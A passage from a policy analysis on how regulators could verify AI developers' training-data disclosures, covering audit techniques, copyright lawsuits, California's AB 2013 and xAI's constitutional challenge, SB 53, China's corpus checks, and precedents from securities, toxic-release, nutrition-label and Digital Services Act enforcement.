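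An auditor who checks only some steps can still miss the false ones. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, calculate that randomly checking 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of finding a single false step and a 41% chance of finding at least one if there are ten. Their system for checking outsourced fine-tuning concentrates on steps whose records look unusual. It cut the time needed to catch one kind of cheating by roughly half or more, but took 38% longer than random checks when the cheating left no unusual records. They also stress that sealing a record prevents later edits but does not make its contents true.

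These methods show auditors a great deal, so companies with secret models will resist them. Two alternatives rely on secure hardware, chips that isolate a computation and sign a statement of what they ran. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes storing fingerprints during training and recomputing selected parts inside such hardware. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, have the hardware certify which dataset a company used, with less than 11% overhead for common operations. They assume that nobody physically tampers with the chips, which is a big assumption when the company under inspection owns them.

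Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a full training run this way still takes far too much computation, and cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes per training step for a small image model. The paper's method proves how a model scores on questions that an auditor chooses after the model is fixed. That could help the AI Office trust a safety test of a secret model, but it would not verify the training data.

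For officials to repeat and check training, a developer would have to keep the following records:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The exact data for each stage, in the order of use | To search for omissions and draw samples |
| Fingerprints, handed over before officials choose what to check | To detect substitutions |
| Code for filtering and training, with settings and random seeds | To repeat a step |
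| Regular snapshots of the full training state | To start from the right point, which the weights alone do not allow |
| Hardware and software versions | To explain small differences |
| For reinforcement learning, the tasks, scoring rules and attempts | To show what the model practised and what training rewarded |

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At four bytes per token, Fernhill's 12 trillion tokens would take up 48 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. If the model had 200 billion parameters, each snapshot would add roughly 2.4 terabytes. Fernhill's lawyers would probably worry more that rightsholders could demand the complete record in court.

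### What lawsuits have revealed

In American lawsuits, discovery lets each side demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath. This can reveal much more than the model does, as it did in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Ahmed and colleagues note that the writers who sued had no compelling evidence that the company's models could reproduce their books. But company records and testimony showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The judge also found in June 2025 that Anthropic had kept pirated copies after deciding not to train on them, so a download record alone does not prove that a developer used a work in training.

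In the New York litigation, lawyers for newspapers searched OpenAI's training data on computers the company had set up for them. They told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours on the search and that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their work by accident. OpenAI disputed their account. Shen and colleagues, discussing a similar inspection in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, warn that a search for matching phrases can miss paraphrases and translations.

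In July 2026, the newspapers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They accused the company of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If the accusation is true, a regulator could ask OpenAI to run the same kind of search for virology papers.

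Lawsuits are slow, and the parties, rather than regulators, decide what evidence to seek. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in November 2026 the judge had still not decided whether the training was fair use (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Courts usually keep much of the evidence confidential, but some becomes public, such as internal OpenAI and Microsoft records on paywalls and competition with publishers (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). Officials can compare such records with a company's training summary.

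### Insiders and suppliers

A whistleblower can tell a regulator what to look for, which is the hardest part of finding an omission. If an engineer tells the AI Office, through its whistleblower tool, that Fernhill trained on a particular folder of biology papers, officials can request that folder by name. Officials would still need to check the claim, because the engineer could be mistaken or know about only one stage of training.

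Suppliers have their own records of what they sold. Fernhill's contract with its data broker should match the broker's invoices and delivery logs, and a discrepancy would be a reason to ask questions. Shen and colleagues expect that checks on this part of the supply chain may have to start with complaints from vendors or data workers. Requests under Article 91 go to the model's provider, so the AI Office can demand Fernhill's copy of the contract but would need the broker's cooperation to see its records.

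Website owners can help a regulator check disclosures about crawled data, because their server logs show when a crawler visited and which pages it took. No outside party has comparable records of synthetic data or reinforcement learning tasks that a company produced itself.

### What a safety regulator could use directly

The AI Office could use some of these methods now, while others depend on what the developer has kept:

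| Method | Can it reveal an unknown omission? | What the AI Office would need |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | No, officials must already suspect a text | Token probabilities and, ideally, earlier versions of the model |
| Extraction | No, officials must already suspect a text | Ordinary access to the model |
| Random sampling | Yes, if the material is common enough | The dataset, and a reason why documents are not sufficient |
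| Repeating training steps | Yes, if officials check the right steps | Complete records and suitable computers |
| Secure hardware | Partly, by certifying which dataset went into a run | A provider that trained on such hardware |
| Court discovery | Yes | Evidence that has become public |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | An insider willing to talk |
| Supplier and licensing records | Yes, for data from outside suppliers | The provider's contracts and invoices |

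The most practical way to check a frontier model's disclosure is probably for officials to choose search terms, have the provider search its training data for them, andấcheck the answer against a random sample. Officials would do better to request the search under the safety duties in Article 55, since the Commission has ruled out such checks when it supervises training summaries. The copyright cases may still help officials by giving companies reasons to preserve their data and build tools to search it.

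Officials have fewer options for an open-weight model below the systemic-risk threshold. They can read its token probabilities directly, but its developer may have kept few records. They might then have to rely on membership inference and extraction, neither of which can show that the developer's summary is complete.

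## How do other AI disclosure laws compare?

Outside the EU, no disclosure law yet lets regulators use a developer's duty to publicly describe its training data as grounds to inspect a model for safety. California regulates training data and catastrophic risk in two separate laws. China comes closest to using data rules for inspection. Companies there must check samples of their training text before they can register a service, but they mostly check for banned content.

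| Law | What a developer discloses | Who checks it | Penalty | Link to a safety power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, data duties | A public training summary | The AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Evaluation of the model, if documents leave doubts about compliance |
| California AB 2013 | A public "high-level summary" of datasets | No named enforcer, probably the state attorney general | None of its own | None |
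| California SB 53 | A public safety framework and reports on new models; serious incidents to the state | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Safety is its subject, but it gives no power to examine a model |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | As for SB 53 |
| China's generative AI standard | An assessment of training text and of the model's answers, to the regulator | The company or an assessor it hires, then the regulator | No registration | The same assessment covers the model's answers |
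| United Kingdom | Nothing by law | Nobody | None | None |

### California's training data law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. The developer must post a summary of its datasets on its website, covering twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
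- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
- the number of data points, which may be a general range;
- the types of data points;
- whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
- whether they include personal information;
- whether they include aggregate consumer information;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose;
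- when the developer collected the data;
- when it first used the data;
- whether it used synthetic data.

On paper, parts of California's law would serve a safety regulator better than the EU's public template. In California, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must provide a summary if the change materially affects what the system does or how well it does it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning is too small to trigger the EU duty. A firm that fine-tuned an open model on a few thousand examples to remove its refusals, then offered the result to the public, would therefore have to describe those examples in California but probably not in the EU. The California law also counts testing and validation as training, so the summary should cover the data used for them.

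The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. It has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

How much a developer must write is much less clear. Half of the twelve items begin with "whether", so a one-word answer might be enough for most of those. Fernhill, an invented company, could read the duty to name the sources of its datasets in two ways. If every dataset counts, Fernhill must name its small collection of biology papers, which it could leave unnamed under the EU template, and explain what the collection was for. If broad categories are enough, it can write only "publicly available data".

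The law names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Popular AI reports that a committee of the state assembly expected the law to be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department asked for money to monitor and enforce the duty. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which is trivial for a frontier developer unless a court counts each user or each day as a separate violation. Shen and colleagues, who use this law as an example, describe an "enforcement gap" between what disclosure rules require and what anyone does to ensure compliance.

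AB 2013 also does not entitle officials to see the datasets behind a summary, or to test the model if the summary looks wrong.

### What companies posted

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published some form of disclosure by 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. They were slower in Europe, where researchers looking for EU summaries that month found none from these companies.

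The documents give little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the company's systems together. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the size of the datasets as trillions of tokens. By contrast, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU, covers a single model and its later releases.

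Anthropic's disclosure drew a similar complaint. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* calls it "maximally vague" and finds little in it beyond standard industry practice, such as the use of web scrapers. The article suggests that the law could also have helped by making companies examine their own data and leave a paper trail. This resembles the institutional claim in the foothold argument, except that the company would accumulate the records instead of the regulator. The writer doubts that the law had this effect here, because a company can produce such a general text without examining its data.

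Other companies may copy these documents. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thinks many developers had been waiting for the largest ones to publish and will probably base their own summaries on theirs. In *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), PYMNTS likewise expects broad descriptions to become the usual way to comply. Without a regulator to reject weak summaries, the first companies to publish have in effect set the standard.

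### xAI's trade secret argument

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, shortly before the law took effect. On 16 January 2026 it asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the case.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets. Suppose two companies train models on legal texts, and one takes them from court websites while the other also uses less obvious sources. A rival that learned of those sources could collect the same material and catch up. xAI adds that it keeps such details secret with confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees can see a dataset and for how long.

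xAI next relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. xAI argues that forced publication takes all of that property, because it destroys the secret, and that California offers no compensation. In case the court decides to weigh the circumstances instead, xAI also argues that it could not have expected to lose its secrets, because it began investing in early 2023, before the bill was introduced.

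That last point is weaker for newer models. In *Monsanto*, the Court found no taking of data the company submitted after the law made clear that the government might disclose it. Similarly, developers that have built models since September 2024 did so knowing about the California law.

California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI helped the state's case by posting a limited disclosure "as a precaution" and telling the court that it does not reveal trade secrets. The company says the risk is that California will find this disclosure insufficient. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, suggests that the trade secret claim would weaken if the state accepted general summaries. xAI argues on appeal that even a partial account of its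 sources could tip off rivals.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. The complaint is morally fair but legally weak, because courts have accepted that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

If California requires less detail in training data summaries, its law is easier to defend against xAI's trade secret claim, but the summaries are less useful to anyone assessing a model. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would avoid much of this problem, and xAI itself complains that the law gives it no way to mark information as confidential.

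### The compelled speech argument

xAI also relies on the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's choice to stay silent as well as to speak. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and fits that interest closely. Few laws survive this test. xAI's best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies.

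xAI calls the training data law an attempt to influence what its models say. Supporters hoped that disclosure would expose biased data, and xAI argues that pressure on a model's data is indirect pressure on its opinions. The company also says the law would fail an easier test, because consumers care about how well a model performs and learn little from a list of its inputs. Test results, such as those in the model cards it already publishes, would serve them better.

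This is close to the main objection to the foothold argument, which is that an official who wants to know what a model can do should test it. But the objection is weaker for consumers than for the AI Office, because consumers cannot run a biosecurity evaluation and must rely on whatever the company chooses to publish.

California treats the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's brief, which argues that the summaries give people facts that help them choose between AI models. If the summaries are commercial speech, a court could apply one of two tests that are easier for the state to meet. Under the *Zauderer* test, a state can usually require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they are not unduly burdensome. Under the *Central Hudson* test, a law must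 directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

xAI's remaining argument is that the law is too vague. It does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long. OpenAI's short text and the two readings open to Fernhill suggest that the complaint has some basis, though so far the vagueness has mostly helped developers.

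### The ruling and the appeal

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, and he applied the *Central Hudson* test. Bernal doubted that information about datasets would be useless to every consumer, and gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data. A safety official could similarly want to know whether a model was trained on virology data.

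On vagueness, the judge pointed to the list of twelve items and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. The judge also criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

The state won narrowly. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually succeed under *Central Hudson*, since further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use or that the law requires too much. The judge also accepted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and xAI's appeal relies partly on this point. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argued that curiosity was the only interest California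 had put forward and that the judge had speculated about what the state might prove later.

A stated safety purpose might have made the law easier to defend. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by a coalition of scholars and civil society groups, proposes further purposes. It compares the summary to an ingredient label and argues for the lenient *Zauderer* test. Its examples include parents who want to know whether a chatbot's training data is known to contain child sexual abuse material.

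The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, also sided with the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate, and that the state's law does not unduly burden xAI.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The worry is reasonable because almost any fact about a product could interest some customer. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision. The duty to post a summary remains in force, and the district court has paused its proceedings. Even a ruling for California would decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the constitutional questions would return to the lower court.

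Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws, including future ones. xAI (2026) also argued in a March brief to the Supreme Court that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle. If the courts agree, laws that require developers to publish their safety plans could also be at risk.

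### Safety disclosure without data disclosure

California's other law, SB 53, deals with safety directly. Signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and summarising their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

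SB 53 does not require a description of training data, and AB 2013, the training data law, does not require information about risk. xAI nevertheless cited its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, the kind of document SB 53 requires, as its AB 2013 disclosure. A company can put both disclosures in one file, but no official is responsible for reading them together.

Separate laws have practical advantages. If the courts strike down AB 2013 because its summaries reveal trade secrets, SB 53 would not automatically be struck down too. A safety law can also cover risks that a training data summary would not. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. In Europe, it is still disputed whether the AI Act covers internally used models before their release.

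SB 53 gives officials no power to enter a company, test its model or demand its data. It relies on developers' own disclosures, backed by civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A false account of a data filter could breach the law, but the attorney general would have to investigate it using general legal powers.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. According to the foothold argument, data duties could help build institutions for safety supervision, but New York created this one without such duties.

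Both states face pressure from the federal government. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including those that may violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. xAI makes the same First Amendment argument. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

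### China's checks on training text

China makes companies examine training data before release. A company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must assess its security and register it with the authorities. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set detailed requirements for the assessment, and a national standard that grew out of it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lays down several checks on training text, which it calls the corpus:

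- Before collecting from a source, the company samples it, and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.
- After collecting the data, the company checks it again against the same 5% limit.
- For the assessment, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must pass.
- Keyword searches and classifiers check at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

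The assessment also covers the finished model. The company asks it 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company can carry out the whole assessment itself or hire an assessor, and it submits the report when it registers. Officials can then test the service. The data review is therefore largely self-assessment, although a company that fails cannot lawfully launch.

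This system shows that a government can require a check of the actual data, rather than a description of it, before a model is released. It also puts evidence about the data and the model's behaviour in the same file, which neither California's law nor the EU's public summary does.

The pass marks would not work well for dangerous capabilities. A corpus passes the human check with up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. About seven items in such a sample would come from Fernhill's biology papers, so Fernhill would pass easily even if the reviewers marked every one of them as hazardous. A pass rate suits content that does harm roughly in proportion to its quantity, such as abuse or propaganda, but a few hundred documents with instructions on modifying a virus may be too many.

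The criteria also differ, covering subversion, discrimination, pornography and infringements of other people's rights, among other things. Some serve political censorship that a democratic government could not copy. The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people or help make biological weapons, but it doesn't require them to test the data for these risks. The registration rules apply only to services for the public, so they don't cover a laboratory's internal research models.

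### Britain and the Federal Trade Commission

Britain has debated a training data disclosure duty without adopting one. While Parliament was considering what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they used, and the House of Commons removed the duty each time. On this issue, the final Act only required the government to report on copyright and AI, including transparency. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its access to the models does not depend on a disclosure duty, but a developer could withdraw that access.

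In the United States, a general federal consumer protection law has gone further in addressing safety than California's data law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2026 the FTC sent AI developers demands that covered safety incidents. If a company promises to test its agents securely and does not, the promise may be deceptive, regardless of what the model was trained on.

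The FTC has also acted against AI models because of misconduct over data. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos, because the company had misled users about how it used the technology and whether it deleted their photos. The case concerned privacy and rested on a broken promise to customers, not on a duty to publish a training summary.

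## Have disclosure duties in other fields grown into inspection?

AI disclosure laws are too new to show how disclosure duties change over decades, but other fields have older ones. Of the five cases compared here, only US securities law grew from disclosure into regular inspection, in this case of the auditors who vouch for companies' disclosures. That took almost 70 years and two major accounting scandals. US rules on toxic releases and nutrition labels did not grow into regular inspection, and in the two European cases regulators had inspection powers from the start.

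| Case | What companies disclosed | Did inspection follow? | Main reason | What people measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities, from 1933 | Their finances | Yes, of auditors, after 2002 | Enron and WorldCom | Faults in audits, share prices |
| US toxic releases, from 1986 | Estimated releases of listed chemicals | Very little | Plants could estimate, and few outsiders could check | Reported releases, and pollution in the air |
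| US nutrition labels, law of 1990 | Nutrients in each serving | Two rounds of random tests, then only targeted ones | Limited money and other priorities | Share of labels within the allowed range |
| EU online platforms, from 2023 | Advertisements, data for researchers, risk assessments | Yes | Legislators put the powers in the same law | Safety of goods that testers bought |
| ChatGPT in Italy, from 2023 | How OpenAI used personal data | An investigation, under existing powers | A data leak and doubts about training data | Nothing systematic |

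### Research on mandatory disclosure

In *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil (2007) compared 18 disclosure policies. They argue that disclosure works when people use the information in decisions they already make, and companies notice this and change their behaviour. One success they cite is Los Angeles County, which made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Health inspectors were already visiting the kitchens, so inspection came before disclosure there and made the grades trustworthy.

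They also explain why many disclosure laws start out weak. The companies that bear the cost are organised, while the people who would benefit are scattered, so legislators settle for a compromise that later either improves or gets worse. The history of the EU's training summary only partly fits this explanation, because rightsholders were organised too.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2014) are more pessimistic in *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They argue that people rarely read or understand disclosures, and that lawmakers like them because they cost the government little and look like action. The first problem matters less for the AI Office, whose staff are paid to read summaries. The lawmakers' motive is a more serious problem for the foothold argument, because a legislature that chooses disclosure to avoid a stricter rule may be replacing inspection rather than preparing for it.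 The AI Act is a partial exception because it also imposes safety duties.

### Company accounts and their auditors

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies that wanted to sell shares to the public to disclose their finances and have an independent accountant certify the figures. When a senator asked at a hearing that year who audited the auditors, a leading accountant replied that their conscience did. In 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could investigate fraud and examine stockbrokers' records. Brokers therefore faced inspection almost at once, but nobody regularly inspected the accountants.

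The first big scandal did not change this. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented much of its inventory and many of the debts it said customers owed it. Its auditors had not looked in the warehouses. The profession adopted stricter rules of its own, and after more failures in the 1970s the large firms began to review each other's work. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review a few weeks after Enron, one of Andersen's biggest clients, went bankrupt in December 2001.

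WorldCom, also an Andersen client, admitted in June 2002 that it had misreported billions of dollars. The following month, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors can read the working papers behind an audit, much as an official overseeing AI might want to read the records behind a training summary.

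In 2023, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The share among all audits is probably lower, because the board picks risky ones to review. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) provides better evidence that inspection helps. Foreign auditors whose governments let the board inspect them reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls, and doubts about whether clients would survive, more often than those whose governments did not.

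Investors apparently saw some value in companies' disclosures even before anyone inspected the auditors. In 1964, Congress extended the reporting rules to large companies outside the main exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) found in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* that shares in the most affected companies gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more than expected.

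### Toxic releases

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A smaller leak followed in West Virginia, and in 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturing plants had to report how much of each listed chemical they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to publish the figures. Plants did not have to take new measurements, and those without suitable data could submit a reasonable estimate.

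The publicity had an early effect. In 1988, just before the first reports were due, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. James Hamilton calculated in *Pollution as News* (1995) that the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA published the figures in June 1989. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

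It is unclear how much of this decline was real and how much of it the inventory caused. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 directly regulated many of the same chemicals during the same years. In *What Do We Really Know?*, Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might come from plants that no longer had to report because their use of a chemical was slightly below the legal threshold. The AI Act's template has a similar threshold. The invented company Fernhill must name any public dataset of more than 180 billion tokens, so it could keep a 200-billion-token dataset off the list by using only 170 billion of its tokens.

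In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared self-reported emissions of 12 chemicals with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Large reported drops did not always match a similar drop in the air. De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported amounts. In many sets of real measurements, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common, and invented numbers often break this pattern. The amounts reported for lead and nitric acid did not fit it.

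The EPA visited some plants, but early enforcement concentrated on those that had filed no report at all, as the AI Office did when it wrote to companies without training summaries. Spotting a missing document takes much less time than checking an existing one. The inventory probably helped safety more through politics, because supporters of the 1990 amendments used its figures to argue for direct limits on toxic air pollution, which came with their own permits and inspections. Disclosure therefore indirectly helped bring about inspections, although the later rules covered the same chemicals as the disclosure.

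### Nutrition labels

Most packaged food in the United States has carried a standard nutrition label since 1994, under a 1990 law. *Nutrition Labeling* (1994), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that few labels would undergo laboratory analysis and that officials could not tell whether the numbers were right just by looking at the labels. Similarly, an official who only checks that a training summary has been filled in cannot tell whether it is accurate.

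The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did test 300 randomly chosen products in 1994 and another 300 in 1996. The results come from GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008):

| Result | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| All nutrients tested: within the allowed range | 87% | 91% |
| Vitamin A: outside the range | 48% | 47% |
| Vitamin C: outside the range | 48% | 12% |
| Iron: outside the range | 32% | 31% |

Shen and colleagues, who use nutrition labels as a warning for AI policy, mention only that 48% of products misstated vitamins A and C in 1994. The figure is right for each vitamin, but most labels were accurate about most nutrients, and the vitamin C results improved greatly in two years. Some of the vitamin A error may also have come from the difficulty of measuring it.

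The FDA then stopped random testing. Its officials told GAO that they lacked resources, had other priorities and planned no more such studies. The Department of Agriculture, which oversees meat and poultry, apparently gave up random sampling too, according to *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), a summary of an argument by the law professor Lisa Heinzerling.

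The FDA continued targeted testing, and 24% of the 1,651 products it tested from 2000 to 2006 broke the rules. Many of these products already looked suspicious to an investigator, so the tests can catch individual offenders but cannot show how accurate labels are in general. The FDA could not give GAO any results for 2007 because the person who analysed them had retired. The foothold argument's institutional claim assumes that a regulator accumulates knowledge as it enforces a duty, but the FDA lost much of that knowledge when this employee left.

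FDA investigators inspected factories for food safety and were instructed to check at least three labels while they were there. Safety inspection therefore supported the disclosure duty, the reverse of what the foothold argument predicts. That support was limited. Between 2001 and 2007, the number of American food firms under the FDA rose from about 51,000 to more than 65,000, while the number inspected fell slightly, to 14,566. GAO also noted that officials who check imported food at the border cannot see the recipe, the ingredients on the shelves or the production process, which all help to reveal a false label.

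### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest precedent, since the European Commission enforces it against the largest companies and Virkkunen is responsible for both laws. Since August 2023, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have had to keep a public archive of advertisements, let researchers use public data, assess the risks their services create, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission can demand information, inspect premises and ask for explanations of algorithms. The DSA provided for both disclosure and inspection, so inspection did not have to grow out of disclosure.

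The first fine under the Digital Services Act, in December 2025, was for three transparency breaches by X, formerly Twitter. X deceived users by letting anyone buy the blue checkmark it used for "verified" accounts, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Its advertisement archive was also too incomplete and unreliable for researchers to use to look for threats, as Pingen explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). Finally, X obstructed researchers seeking access to public data, which undermined research into systemic risks, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

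The next two fines, on the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress, were for failing to deal with risks:

| Company | Main grounds | Case opened | Fine | Time taken | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Transparency and deceptive design | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 months | €120 million |
| Temu | Poor risk assessment | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 months | €200 million |
| AliExpress | Poor risk assessment and weak measures | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months | €550 million |

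Transparency breaches seem somewhat easier to resolve when one company faces both kinds of charge. The Commission fined X over transparency while it was still investigating how the company dealt with illegal content. AliExpress settled the questions about advertising, recommendations and seller identity in June 2025 by making binding commitments, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, but the dispute about risk went on for another year. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, reports only preliminary findings on Meta's handling of scam advertisements, in a case that began in April 2024.

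The exception is the case against Temu, which was about risk and finished faster than the transparency case against X. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials proved the case by reading Temu's risk assessment, sending two requests for information, using data from customs officers, and having an outside organisation buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers selected failed basic safety tests. Temu's assessment had relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal goods.

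Officials had to prove only that Temu had not assessed the danger properly, not that a particular charger had hurt anyone. The AI Office could build a case under Article 55 in the same way, by comparing a developer's report on its model with independent tests. It would then have less reason to start with a training summary on the grounds that such a case looks easier. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) concludes that such risk assessments are becoming a central enforcement tool.

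Even a simple breach can lead to a complicated case. X is asking the EU's General Court to annul its fine, and the US government applied in September 2026 to support the company (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

The companies' promises also varied in value. After some clarification, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its advertising archive and researcher access, although a board of national regulators had called parts of it insufficient. The Commission found that AliExpress's earlier commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification. In the plan that the Commission accepted in October 2026, Temu promises "reliable metrics" for its progress, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

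The DSA's first fine came about 27 months after its duties began to apply to the largest platforms. At that pace, counting from August 2026, the first fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would come around November 2028. The AI Office may well need longer. Christoph points out that the officials enforcing the DSA had a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases.

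### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator in Europe to force a change in a major chatbot. In March 2023 a software bug in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some payment details. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante objected that the company had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for using personal data in training, and did not check users' ages.

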